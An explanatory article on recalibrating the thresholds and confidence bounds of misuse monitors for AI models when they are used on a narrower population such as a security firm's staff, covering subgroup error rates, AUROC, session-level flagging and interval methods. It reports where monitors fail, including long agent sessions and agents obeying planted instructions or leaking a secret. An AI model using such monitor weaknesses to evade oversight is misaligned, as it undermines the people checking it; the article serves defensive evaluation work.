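# Recalibrating a monitor's thresholds and error bounds for a narrower population

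## What a monitor's threshold and error bounds describe

A monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags misuse or forbidden content. Companies that run large language models use monitors because clever prompts can still get past the models' safety training. A flag may block a reply or send the conversation to a human reviewer. The monitor usually gives each item a numerical score and flags every item that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the operator.

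Developers tend to publish a monitor's error rates from a pooled evaluation set, which is test data from several populations scored together. The monitor may then be used on a much narrower population, such as the staff of a security firm or the speakers of one language. Recalibration means setting the threshold and its error bounds again for this narrower group, called the operating population. Whether recalibration is worthwhile depends on what the original threshold and error bounds described.

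### Scores and error rates

Monitors produce scores in different ways. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) mostly prompt a language model to rate how suspicious a conversation looks from 1 to 10. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train probes, which are small models that take in the activations Google's Gemini already computes while processing a prompt. Once a threshold is set, the same two rates describe the errors of either kind of monitor. These are the false positive rate, which is the share of benign items the monitor flags, and recall, which is the share of harmful items it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, so higher recall tends to come with more false positives.

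Neither rate depends on prevalence (the share of items that are harmful), but precision (the share of flags that are correct) does, as Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. The two rates can be safely applied to a new deployment only if its benign items are of the same kind as before, and so are its harmful ones. A move from general chat to security work changes the kind of items the monitor sees, so rates measured on general chat may not hold.

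A rate measured on a test set is also only an estimate. Its uncertainty is usually expressed as a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, typically 95%. Each end of the range is a confidence bound. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a credit-card fraud detector that flagged 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions. The observed rate is 0.0093%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. The upper bound is about three times the lower, despite the large sample, because so few transactions were flagged. The interval covers only chance variation in samples from one source of data and makes no allowance for a change of source.

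### Choosing a threshold from benign scores

Most operators start from a false positive budget, the highest false positive rate they are willing to accept. Pramod and colleagues explain that blocking or reviewing a harmless conversation always has some drawback, and that an operator has the resources to absorb only a few such errors. They therefore report recall at a false positive rate of at most 10%, which is high for a consumer product.

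The operator runs the monitor on a calibration set of benign items, sorts the scores from high to low, and sets the threshold so that the share of scores at or above it just fits the false-positive budget. With 10,000 benign scores and a 1% budget, the threshold goes at about the 100th highest score. The calculation uses no harmful examples, so it doesn't guarantee any particular level of recall, which the operator has to measure separately.

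Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, defends this reliance on benign data because attacks change fast and are hard to enumerate or label, while benign traffic is plentiful and comparatively stable. Anthropic follows a similar practice. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several test systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues, and report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Both percentages depend on which users' conversations were measured.

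Instead of fixing a false-positive budget, Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors, so it depends on harmful examples as well as benign ones. A false positive on an ordinary prompt gets a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a benign security question that resembles an attack only 2. They say that occasional false alarms on such questions are acceptable. That seems sensible for a general assistant, but a security firm would be unlikely to choose the same weights.

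In machine learning, "calibration" can also mean probability calibration, which adjusts the scores to match true probabilities, so that about 70% of items scoring 0.7 are harmful. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are the standard methods. They need both harmful and benign examples, and their output becomes inaccurate when prevalence changes. Threshold recalibration can change only the cutoff and leave the scores as they are.

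Good probability calibration does not determine the false positive rate either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two groups, one with 50% actual positives and the other with 30%. The score is calibrated in both, but at a common threshold of 0.50 the false positive rate is 26.7% in the group with the higher base rate and 9.3% in the other. Where more items are harmful, calibrated probabilities are higher for benign items too, so more of them cross a fixed threshold.

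### One pooled rate and the groups inside it

Suppose a developer has already fixed a threshold and now tests it on 10,000 benign conversations. The counts below are invented.

| Kind of conversation | Benign conversations | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Programming | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Security work | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |

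The exact 95% interval for the pooled rate, calculated from the binomial distribution rather than an approximation, is about 0.63% to 1.0%. An operator with a 1% budget would consider that a pass. But if a security firm installed the same monitor at the same threshold, the monitor would flag about 8% of its staff's harmless conversations. This is the realised false positive rate, the rate a fixed threshold produces on a given population, whatever rate the developer set it for.

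Both figures are correct, and simple bookkeeping connects them. Every flagged conversation belongs to exactly one group, so the pooled count of flags is the sum of the groups' counts. Divide by the total, and each group's contribution becomes its share of the data times its own rate:

pooled rate = sum over groups of (group's share × group's rate)

0.8% = 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 3% + 0.01 × 8%

By the mixture identity, the pooled flag rate is the average of each group's rate, weighted by its share of conversations. The pooled interval bounds that average for this particular mix, but it does not bound any single group's rate. Security work contributes only 0.08 of a percentage point to the pooled rate of 0.80%. If the monitor had flagged no security conversations, the pooled rate would have been 0.72%, and if it had flagged twice as many, 0.88%. Both values are inside the interval of 0.63% to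 1.0%. Someone who knew only that there were 80 flags in total and 100 security conversations could not rule out that all 80 flags were on security conversations.

Real evaluations show the same pattern. At the same threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flags 0.7% of ordinary short benign prompts, 6.71% of short benign security prompts and 11.48% of longer benign conversations about security. They chose the threshold on validation data that contained no benign security prompts. False positive rates can also vary widely within a single subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the predecessor of Anthropic's current system, reports a rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions of one exam benchmark and 26.05% on those of a harder one.

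Recall follows the same identity, except that the shares are now shares of the harmful items. Suppose the developer also tests 400 harmful conversations and the monitor catches 380, or 95%. Twenty of the 400 come from security work, and the monitor catches 15 of those, or 75%. Security makes up 5% of the harmful conversations but 1% of the benign ones, so the two pooled rates average over different mixtures. The firm would get more false alarms and more misses than the published figures suggest. Moving the threshold cannot fix both, because a move that reduces one can only increase the other.

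### Two changes when the population narrows

When the operator looks only at security work instead of the whole pool, the false positive rate rises from 0.8% to 8% in this example. The interval also widens, because only 100 of the 10,000 benign conversations remain. It runs from about 3.5% to 15% when computed the same way as the pooled interval. The interval for recall, based on the 20 remaining harmful conversations, runs from about 51% to 91%.

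These changes have different causes, and either can occur without the other. If the monitor had flagged only one of the hundred security conversations, the rate would have been close to the pooled 0.8%, but the interval would still have run from roughly 0.03% to 5.4%. The operator would then have no sign of a problem, but also no good evidence that there wasn't one. With a million labelled security conversations, the interval would be very narrow, but the rate could still be ten times the pooled one.

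Subasi and Chudziak (2026) ran into the sample-size problem in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, an audit of a classifier that screens TikTok videos for children. Over 200 safe clips, the false positive rate was 10.0%, with an interval of 6.6% to 14.9%. They then split the clips by language. The software could not identify the language of 74 clips in the test set, but only 12 of those were safe, and a false positive rate counts only safe clips. The classifier flagged two of the 12. The interval for that group runs from about 5% to 45%, which is compatible with a rate half the pooled one or four times as high.

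Collecting more pooled data gives a more precise estimate for the mixture, but not for security work alone. Suppose the developer collects ten times as many benign conversations in the same proportions, and every group's rate stays the same. The pooled interval narrows to about 0.75% to 0.86%, while the rate on security work is still 8%. The larger pool contains 1,000 security conversations, which would help if someone counted them separately, but the developer had to label 90,000 new conversations to get 900 more about security.

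If the additional 90,000 are all general chat, because chat is easy to collect, the pooled rate falls to 0.53%, but the monitor works no better for any user and there is no new evidence about security work.

### What AUROC leaves out

Research papers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one (ties count half). A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what chance would give. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so it is useful for comparing monitors before anyone has picked one. However, as *The Entanglement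 Wall* (2026) notes, ranking does not determine how many requests a given threshold misclassifies.

The gap can be large. Pramod and colleagues tested two monitors on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Within the 10% budget, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.904 caught 78% of the attacks, and the one with an AUROC of 0.911 caught 94%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case, a monitor for agents that may obey instructions planted in the material they read. Its AUROC over single attempts was 0.922, but at the threshold set for a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had fixed in advance, but that can't easily explain zero detections. The gap arises partly because AUROC also averages over thresholds with false positive rates too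 high for any operator to use.

AUROC is also a pooled figure, and is even less sensitive. The invented test set has 10,000 × 400, or four million, pairs of a benign and a harmful conversation. Both conversations come from security work in only 100 × 20, or 2,000, of those pairs. If the monitor's ranking within security work fell from perfect to chance, and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would drop by 0.00025.

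Computing AUROC for the security conversations alone removes that dilution, but it can still hide a threshold that is wrong for them. Borkan and colleagues describe a group whose benign and harmful examples both score higher than everyone else's. Suppose benign security conversations score between 0.6 and 0.7, harmful ones score above 0.8, and the threshold, which suits general chat, is 0.5. The AUROC within security work is then a perfect 1, yet the monitor flags every benign conversation in it. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would remove all these false positives and still catch every harmful conversation. Where benign and harmful scores overlap, no threshold can separate them completely, and the operator has to decide how much recall to give up or find a better monitor.

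## Choosing the population and the unit of measurement

Before measuring anything, an operator has to decide which conversations the error bound should cover and what counts as one item. The security firm in the invented example could cover everything its staff write or only their security work, and it could count messages or whole conversations. The monitor's false positive rate at a given threshold depends on both choices.

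### What makes a group usable

Operators usually divide traffic by language, subject, type of user or data source (the product or tool an item comes from). For AI agents, which use tools over long series of steps, they also commonly divide it by session length. A monitor can also behave differently on user requests and model replies within one conversation, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives each its own threshold.

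A group needs its own error bound only if its error rate could change what the firm does. The firm might raise the threshold for that group, send its flags to a different reviewer, or decide not to use the monitor there at all. Each extra division also leaves less data per group. Six languages, five subjects and four types of user make 120 groups, so 12,000 benign conversations spread evenly over them leave only 100 in each.

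The operator must also be able to recognise the group while the monitor runs, or it won't know which threshold to apply. User type is easy to recognise when the account records it, although some users may pass for members of another group. Software has to infer language and subject from the content, and it can fail, as it did on 74 of the TikTok clips in Subasi and Chudziak's audit.

Session length can greatly affect how well a monitor performs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns and found that two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their short-session results predicted this. However, length is an awkward way to define a population because it isn't known until the session ends, so a monitor that acts during the session can use only the length so far.

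Finally, the operator needs enough examples, and a random sample of all traffic contains few from a rare group. If the group is Welsh speakers, the operator can find their conversations with language-detection software, but the resulting bound then covers conversations that the software labels as Welsh, which is a slightly different population. That is acceptable if the operator later uses the same software to choose the threshold.

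A group can meet the other tests but have too few cases to measure its error rate precisely. Gao tested a monitor that reads the visible text of agent tasks, at a threshold set for a 5% budget. It raised false alarms in 2 of the 75 cases that could produce one (2.67%). Both came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 2 in 14 (14.29%). Slack tasks are easy to recognise, and a rate that high would matter to most operators. But the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 43%, so the result is a good reason to collect more Slack tasks but too weak to set a threshold on.

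### Messages and sessions

The right unit is whatever a flag acts on. If a flag blocks one message, the operator needs the rate per message. If it stops an agent or sends the whole session to a reviewer, the operator needs the rate per session. A session counts as flagged if any part of it is flagged.

Suppose a benign session has 100 messages and the monitor has a 0.1% chance of flagging each one. If the flags are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so it flags at least one message in about 9.5% of benign sessions. With 10 messages per session, that figure would be about 1%, and with 1,000 messages, about 63%.

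Messages in one session are rarely independent, because they share a user, a subject and often the same pasted text. Without assuming independence, Gao shows only that the session rate lies between the message rate and the message rate times the number of messages in a session, capped at 100%. Here the session rate could be as low as 0.1%, if a few sessions have every message flagged and the rest have none, or as high as 10%, if no session has more than one flag.

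The average number of flags per session is 0.1 in all of these cases, so

share of sessions flagged = 0.1 ÷ average number of flags in a flagged session

Under independence a flagged session has 1.05 flags on average. If flags cluster and the average is 4, only 2.5% of sessions are flagged.

Clustering lowers the overall session rate but can leave a particular group with a much higher one. Suppose each session has 100 messages, and 10% of sessions are about security. Messages in those sessions are flagged at a rate of 1%, and messages in other sessions are never flagged, so the average message rate is still 0.1%. If flags are independent within each security session, the monitor flags 63% of security sessions and 6.3% of all sessions. If every message instead had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, the monitor would flag 9.5% of all sessions.

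Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how much clustering helps in one setting. One AI agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, and a probe tried to detect when the second agent was about to give in. The probe's threshold was set to flag 5% of model calls in benign episodes. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls, so if flags were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. In fact, 59% did. Flags did cluster, but an operator who halted the agent at every flag would still have stopped most episodes in which nothing went wrong.

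Raising the threshold to fix this made the probe miss many more leaks. At the original threshold, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. At a threshold high enough that only about one episode in twenty had a false alarm, it caught 26% of the leaking episodes by the time of the leak. Raghav chose the higher threshold using the test episodes themselves, so even that trade-off may be optimistic.

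The operator cannot work out the session rate without recording which session each message came from, even with more messages from the same sessions. A simple solution is to score each session by its highest-scoring message. A session is flagged exactly when that score reaches the threshold, so the operator can treat sessions as items and set the threshold as before. The drawback is that 10,000 messages from 100 sessions now count as only 100 items.

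The unit also affects what "harmful" means. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) scores whole sessions because a single operation by an agent often can't be labelled harmful or benign, but some sessions are still borderline. When the study also counted sessions in which the agent used poisoned material but the attack did not visibly succeed, its detectors' AUROC changed by between −0.045 and +0.010. When it added sessions in which the agent only loaded the poisoned material, AUROC fell by 0.081 to 0.179. An operator should therefore settle on a definition of "harmful" before measuring recall, particularly if it plans to compare monitors.

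### Groups found by searching the data

If the security firm names its own staff as the population in advance, it can measure the monitor's error rate on them and compute an interval. Someone who searches the data for groups with high error rates has a harder problem, because the search will usually find a group that appears to have a high rate even when none does.

Suppose a developer divides its benign data into 50 groups of 100 conversations, and the true false positive rate is 2% in every group. If the groups are independent, the highest observed rate will be at least 5% in about 93% of repetitions of the test, and at least 6% in about 54%. A developer who looked only at the group with the highest rate would conclude that the monitor had a problem there.

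Statistical tests for differences between groups need to account for the number of groups. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where no difference exists. With 26 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is about 74%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at about the 0.19% level. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it misses many real differences.

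The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the groups by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the group were no different from the rest. With 26 groups, it compares the smallest p-value with 1/26 of the chosen limit, the next with 2/26, and so on, then reports every group up to the last one that passes. The limit applies to the expected share of reports that are false. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which simulates audits of 26 groups, notes that if no group truly differs, every report is false, so this expected share equals the chance of making any report.

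Even after a correction, the measured rate of a selected group tends to be too high, because luck helped it get selected, so a search needs fresh data. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, look for patterns in a language model's errors on one half of the data and check them on the other half. In a test with 160 questions, those that required a long chain of lookups had an error rate 67 percentage points higher than the others in the first half and 48 points higher in the second. The effect was real, but the first estimate was too large.

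They also shuffled the errors so that any pattern found would be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a limit of 10%, still selected at least one pattern in 4.6% to 6.6% of repetitions, depending on the dataset. Checking on the second half reduced this to about 1.5%. Their own method reported false patterns more often, in up to 8.5% of repetitions even after the check.

The drawback is that the method often misses real differences in small samples. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, it confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the method to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. A search that finds no difference in a few hundred items is therefore poor evidence that the groups are alike.

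With more data, searching for groups can find differences that the usual categories miss. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered 22,263 validation images into 15 groups, using the classifier's predictions and a general image model's description of each image. They then assigned 22,281 separate test images to these groups and compared each group's error rates with those of all the other test images, using a Bonferroni correction.

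Recall ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, but only from 39% to 60% across 17 groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age and type of image. After correction, the false positive rate differed significantly in 10 of the 15 discovered groups. The team used Benjamini–Hochberg separately, when looking for recorded attributes that might explain each group. Some groups matched familiar categories, such as images taken from the side. Others had no clear explanation, and two groups with the same rough description differed in recall by 24 percentage points.

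Unexplained groups can still be usable. Assigning a new image to a group doesn't require a diagnosis, so a hospital could send the image to a specialist if its group has a high error rate. But some of the large differences between groups arise partly because the clustering used the classifier's own predictions. The most extreme group consisted of images with high scores, and the classifier flagged about 98% of the healthy patients in it. A developer who searched a monitor's data this way could likewise find a group that is merely the conversations the monitor scores highly. Giving that group its own threshold would be mostly the same as changing the threshold for everyone.

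### Attacked cases and harmful cases

Sometimes the most important division is between kinds of benign case. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied monitors for agents that read emails and calendars in which an attacker may have planted instructions. The main test had 280 cases: 40 with no attack, 99 in which the agent ignored the attack, and 141 in which it chose an unsafe action. A monitor can score well on this mixture by detecting planted instructions, even if it cannot predict whether the agent will obey them.

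Sinha tested a probe on the agent's activations and a classifier that reads a second model's verbal descriptions of those activations. Both had learned to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. The table gives their AUROC as the evaluation population narrows.

| Cases and steps scored | Description classifier | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, all steps | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| Attacked cases, all steps | 0.934 | 0.629 |
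| Attacked cases, only steps before the action | 0.556 | 0.672 |

Restricting the test to attacked cases hardly affected the description classifier. Its score fell sharply only when Sinha also removed the step at which the agent acts, leaving only the period when a warning would be most useful. The 95% interval for the 0.556 score includes 0.5, which is chance. The probe raised an early flag in all 141 unsafe cases, but also in all 99 cases where the agent ignored the attack.

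The evaluation is "double-stratified" because Sinha divided the training data in the same way. Retraining the same kind of probe only on attacked cases raised its score from 0.672 to 0.763, and a stronger probe reached 0.853. The interval for the stronger probe was 0.799 to 0.897, or 0.767 to 0.920 when cases sharing a user task were resampled together. A simple classifier trained on the visible text did just as well, at 0.855. The original monitors had access to the same information, but their training examples had trained them to detect something else.

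Probes for two other models, trained only on attacked cases, reached 0.896 and 0.912, though on the same benchmark. These scores still only measure how well the probes rank cases. At a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe cases, the stronger probe for the first model also flagged 34% of the cases where the agent had ignored the attack. An operator would need a way to recognise attacked cases in use. Sinha also did not measure how often the retrained monitors raise false alarms when there is no attack.

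### When the mix of groups changes

Even a narrow population usually contains several groups, and their shares can change. This matters when an operator chooses between monitors, because the one with the higher AUROC in every group can have the lower pooled AUROC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, by Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), constructs a simple example of this reversal.

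Suppose there are three groups of equal size with the same share of harmful items. Monitor A scores every harmful item above every benign item within each group, so its AUROC there is 1. But it also scores everything in the third group above everything in the second, and everything in the second above everything in the first. In one third of all pairs of a harmful and a benign item, both items come from the same group, and A ranks all of these pairs correctly. It ranks only half of the remaining pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or about 0.667. Monitor B has an AUROC of 0.708 in every group and in every mixture. A therefore has a higher AUROC than B in each group and in every mixture of two groups, but a lower one when all three groups are equally common.

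Monitor A would be excellent if the operator could identify the groups and set a separate threshold for each. With one threshold for all groups, its scores mostly show which group an item belongs to.

MIXAUDIT checks whether one score keeps its lead over another across a chosen range of mixtures. It can certify that the lead holds throughout the range, give a mixture in which it reverses, or leave the question unresolved. The audit covered 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using 11,019 answers from four sets of questions. In the half of the data kept for confirmation, one method beat another on all four sets in 239 pairs, but in 66 of those pairs the order reversed under some mixture.

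Putting each method's scores on a common scale across the four sets removed all 66 reversals. Many reversals also depended on how the answers were marked. Of 62 found in the first half of the data, only 13 persisted in the second half under all three marking schemes. Reversals seem to be a risk with raw scores, but these results don't show how common they are among misuse monitors.

Most of the certificates apply only to the items tested. Extending them to future items takes much more data. In a simulation of the three-group example, the audit confirmed B's lead in the equal mixture in 32 of 500 repetitions with 8,000 items per group, and in all 500 with 32,000. Extending them also assumes that scores and labels within each group stay the same while only the groups' shares change.

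## Computing error bounds from the data of one population

The monitor flagged 8 of 100 benign security conversations and caught 15 of 20 harmful ones. The security firm now needs to know how far the true rates could plausibly be from 8% and 75%.

### Formulas for the interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of flags when the monitor has the same chance of flagging each of n independent items. If it flagged k of them, the 95% interval runs from L to U, where

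probability of k or more flags, if the true rate is L = 2.5%

probability of k or fewer flags, if the true rate is U = 2.5%

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses these equations to bound the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. For 8 flags in 100, L is 3.5% and U is 15.2%. If the true rate were 15.2%, one sample in forty would contain 8 flags or fewer. Statisticians call the method exact because its intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. The percentage is usually higher than 95%, so the intervals are somewhat wider than they need to be.

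The Wilson interval is an approximation based on the normal distribution. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²)

The centre is roughly the rate the firm would get after adding four imaginary items, two of them flagged. The added items pull the centre slightly towards 50%, which matters most in small samples. The older Wald interval has no such correction. It is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

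The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling. A program draws 100 conversations at random from the firm's 100, putting each one back before the next draw, and records the share flagged. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Its main advantage is that it also works for measures with no simple interval formula, such as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

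| Method | 8 flagged of 100 | 15 caught of 20 | 0 flagged of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.5% to 15.2% | 51% to 91% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Wilson | 4.1% to 15.0% | 53% to 89% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Bootstrap | 3% to 14% | 55% to 90% | 0% to 0% |
| Wald | 2.7% to 13.3% | 56% to 94% | 0% to 0% |

The choice of method hardly matters here for the false positive rate, because every interval is well above the pooled one, which ended at 1.0%. It matters more for recall. The exact interval for the pooled recall of 95% runs from 92.4% to 96.9%, and the exact interval for security work ends just below it, at 91.3%. The Wald interval for security work would have overlapped the pooled interval. The bootstrap's upper end can also come out at 95% in some runs, because recall on 20 items can only change in steps of five points.

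The Wald and bootstrap intervals do worst when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, as a monitor's rates should be. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated a classifier with a true recall of 95%, measured on ten items. The 95% Wald interval contained the true value in only 40% of samples, and the bootstrap interval in 38%. This is because the classifier catches all ten items about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and both methods then give an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, and its lowest was 89%, with 11 items.

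Error bounds become more reliable with more data, but slowly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that with 100 items, Wald intervals still captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates from 0% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

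One simulation of very small subgroups looks more reassuring. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) found that Wald intervals captured the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients, 92.9% with 25 and about 95% with 100 or more. However, those intervals were for an index that combines a subgroup's death rate with how much two prediction models differ on that subgroup, so they are weak evidence about a monitor with a false positive rate of 1%. Other small-sample results in the same work were worse. With 25 patients and no true difference between the models, a test reported a difference in 60.6% of simulations, while the large-sample formula predicted 29.2%.

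Arawjo prefers Wilson intervals for simple yes-or-no data, as do Bowyer and colleagues, who consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. That preference makes sense for describing a result. If the firm is promising that a rate is under some limit, the Clopper–Pearson guarantee seems worth the extra width, which in this example is 0.2 of a percentage point at the upper end.

### When the monitor flags nothing

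If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent benign items is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. With no flags in 100 conversations, the bound is 2.95%.

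This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is at the upper end. A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% there, which gives a bound of about 3.7/n and explains the 3.6% in the table. One-sided bounds suit a false positive budget because a rate lower than expected is not a problem. The operator should choose between the two before seeing the data.

The bootstrap fails here because every resample of 100 unflagged conversations is another 100 unflagged conversations, so the interval is 0% to 0% no matter how many resamples are drawn. Anglin fixes this by adding one imaginary flagged item and one imaginary unflagged item before resampling, which gives an interval of 0% to 2.9% in this case.

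The same reasoning shows how many benign items an operator needs. This table gives the smallest sample for which the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is no higher than each limit.

| Flags observed | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-event figures to eight sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for safety. Seven had at least 299 prompts, but the largest had 2,100, too few to support a limit of 0.1% even with no failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test with 520 prompts would produce no failures 59% of the time.

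The table gives minimum sample sizes, and an operator who collects only the minimum will often fail to show that a monitor meets its target, even when it does. Suppose the monitor's true false positive rate is 0.5% and the operator wants to show that it is below 1%. A sample of 299 items must contain no flags, which will happen only 22% of the time. With 1,049 items and up to five flags allowed, the chance of success is still only 57%.

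### Related items counted as independent

Conversations by one employee, like messages in one session, are rarely independent, so ten conversations from one person contain less information than one from each of ten people. The formulas above assume independence, so they produce intervals that are too narrow.

The design effect is the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. If each person contributes about m items,

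design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

Here ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on two items from the same person. When ρ is 0, the items can be treated as independent, and when it is 1, the monitor gives the same result on everything a given person writes.

Suppose ten employees each contributed ten of the firm's 100 benign conversations, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, and the effective sample size is about 53. Using 53 in the Wilson formula, while keeping the rate at 8%, widens the interval from 4.1%–15.0% to 3.2%–18.5%. This interval is still too narrow, because ten people are too few to show how much employees differ. Anglin describes a further correction based on the number of people, which reduces the effective sample size to about 40 and gives an interval of 2.8%–20.6%.

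In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, a true rate of 90% and ρ of about 0.11, an uncorrected 95% interval contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, correcting the sample size raised this to 93.0%, and also correcting for the number of people raised it to 94.7%. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individuals in their answers, gives an example from real data, with 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt, and a ρ of 0.258. The design effect is 5.90, so the answers carry about as much information as 407 independent ones.

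Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent items. Instead, Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval on the raw counts alongside one from a model that includes the clustering. The Wilson interval is already approximate, and simulations support adjusting it. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, also recommend an adjusted Wilson interval, for face-matching systems whose test pairs share photographs.

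Another common correction is clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related questions, such as translations of the same question. Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals were still too narrow in small test sets. A Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate did better in their tests, which didn't include Anglin's corrected Wilson interval.

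If the monitor flags nothing, the firm can't estimate ρ from the data, because there is no variation to measure. It has to assume a value or take one from similar data. If none of 100 conversations is flagged, ten from each of ten people, the upper bound is 3.0% when the conversations are independent. The bound is about 4.2% if ρ is 0.1 and people's individual rates follow a beta distribution, a standard way to model such differences. If everything a person writes gets the same result, there are effectively only ten observations, and the bound is 26%.

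It is better to avoid the problem when collecting data, by taking fewer texts from each of more people. Anglin calculates that, with ρ at 0.1, a 90% rate can be estimated from 400 labelled texts to within 4.3 points if each person contributes 10 texts, but only to within 9.3 points if each contributes 50.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label can bias the estimate itself, and the interval makes no allowance for that. If a share c of the supposedly benign items are really harmful,

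measured false positive rate = (1 − c) × true false positive rate + c × recall

The monitor's flags on those items are correct, but the calculation counts them as errors. If 3 of the firm's 100 conversations labeled benign were actually harmful and the monitor catches 75% of harmful conversations, they would account for about 2.25 of the 8 flags. The true false positive rate would then be about 5.9%.

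The distortion is much larger when the true rate is low. With a true rate of 0.1% and only 1% of the labels wrong, the measured rate would be about 0.85%, more than eight times the true rate. More data with the same labelling problem would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

Reviewers should recheck the flagged items that were labeled benign and also check a random sample of unflagged items. Rechecking only the flagged items finds the mislabeled harmful items that the monitor caught but leaves the ones it missed labeled benign. Moving only the caught items into the harmful set makes recall look better than it is.

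Many developers use a language model to label data because human reviewers are expensive. Arawjo recommends correcting the model's labels with prediction-powered inference. People also label a random subset of the data, and the differences between their labels and the model's are used to estimate the model's bias. Suppose the model marks 70% of 1,000 flagged conversations as harmless. In a random 100 of them, it marks 68% as harmless and human reviewers mark 60%. The simplest version of the method subtracts the eight-point difference from 70%, giving 62%.

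The correction is estimated from 100 conversations, so the interval has to include the correction's random error. Arawjo finds that when a model's scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human scores, combining them with the human labels is as informative as having about 1.5 times as many human labels. A model with a squared correlation below 0.2 is too poor to be useful.

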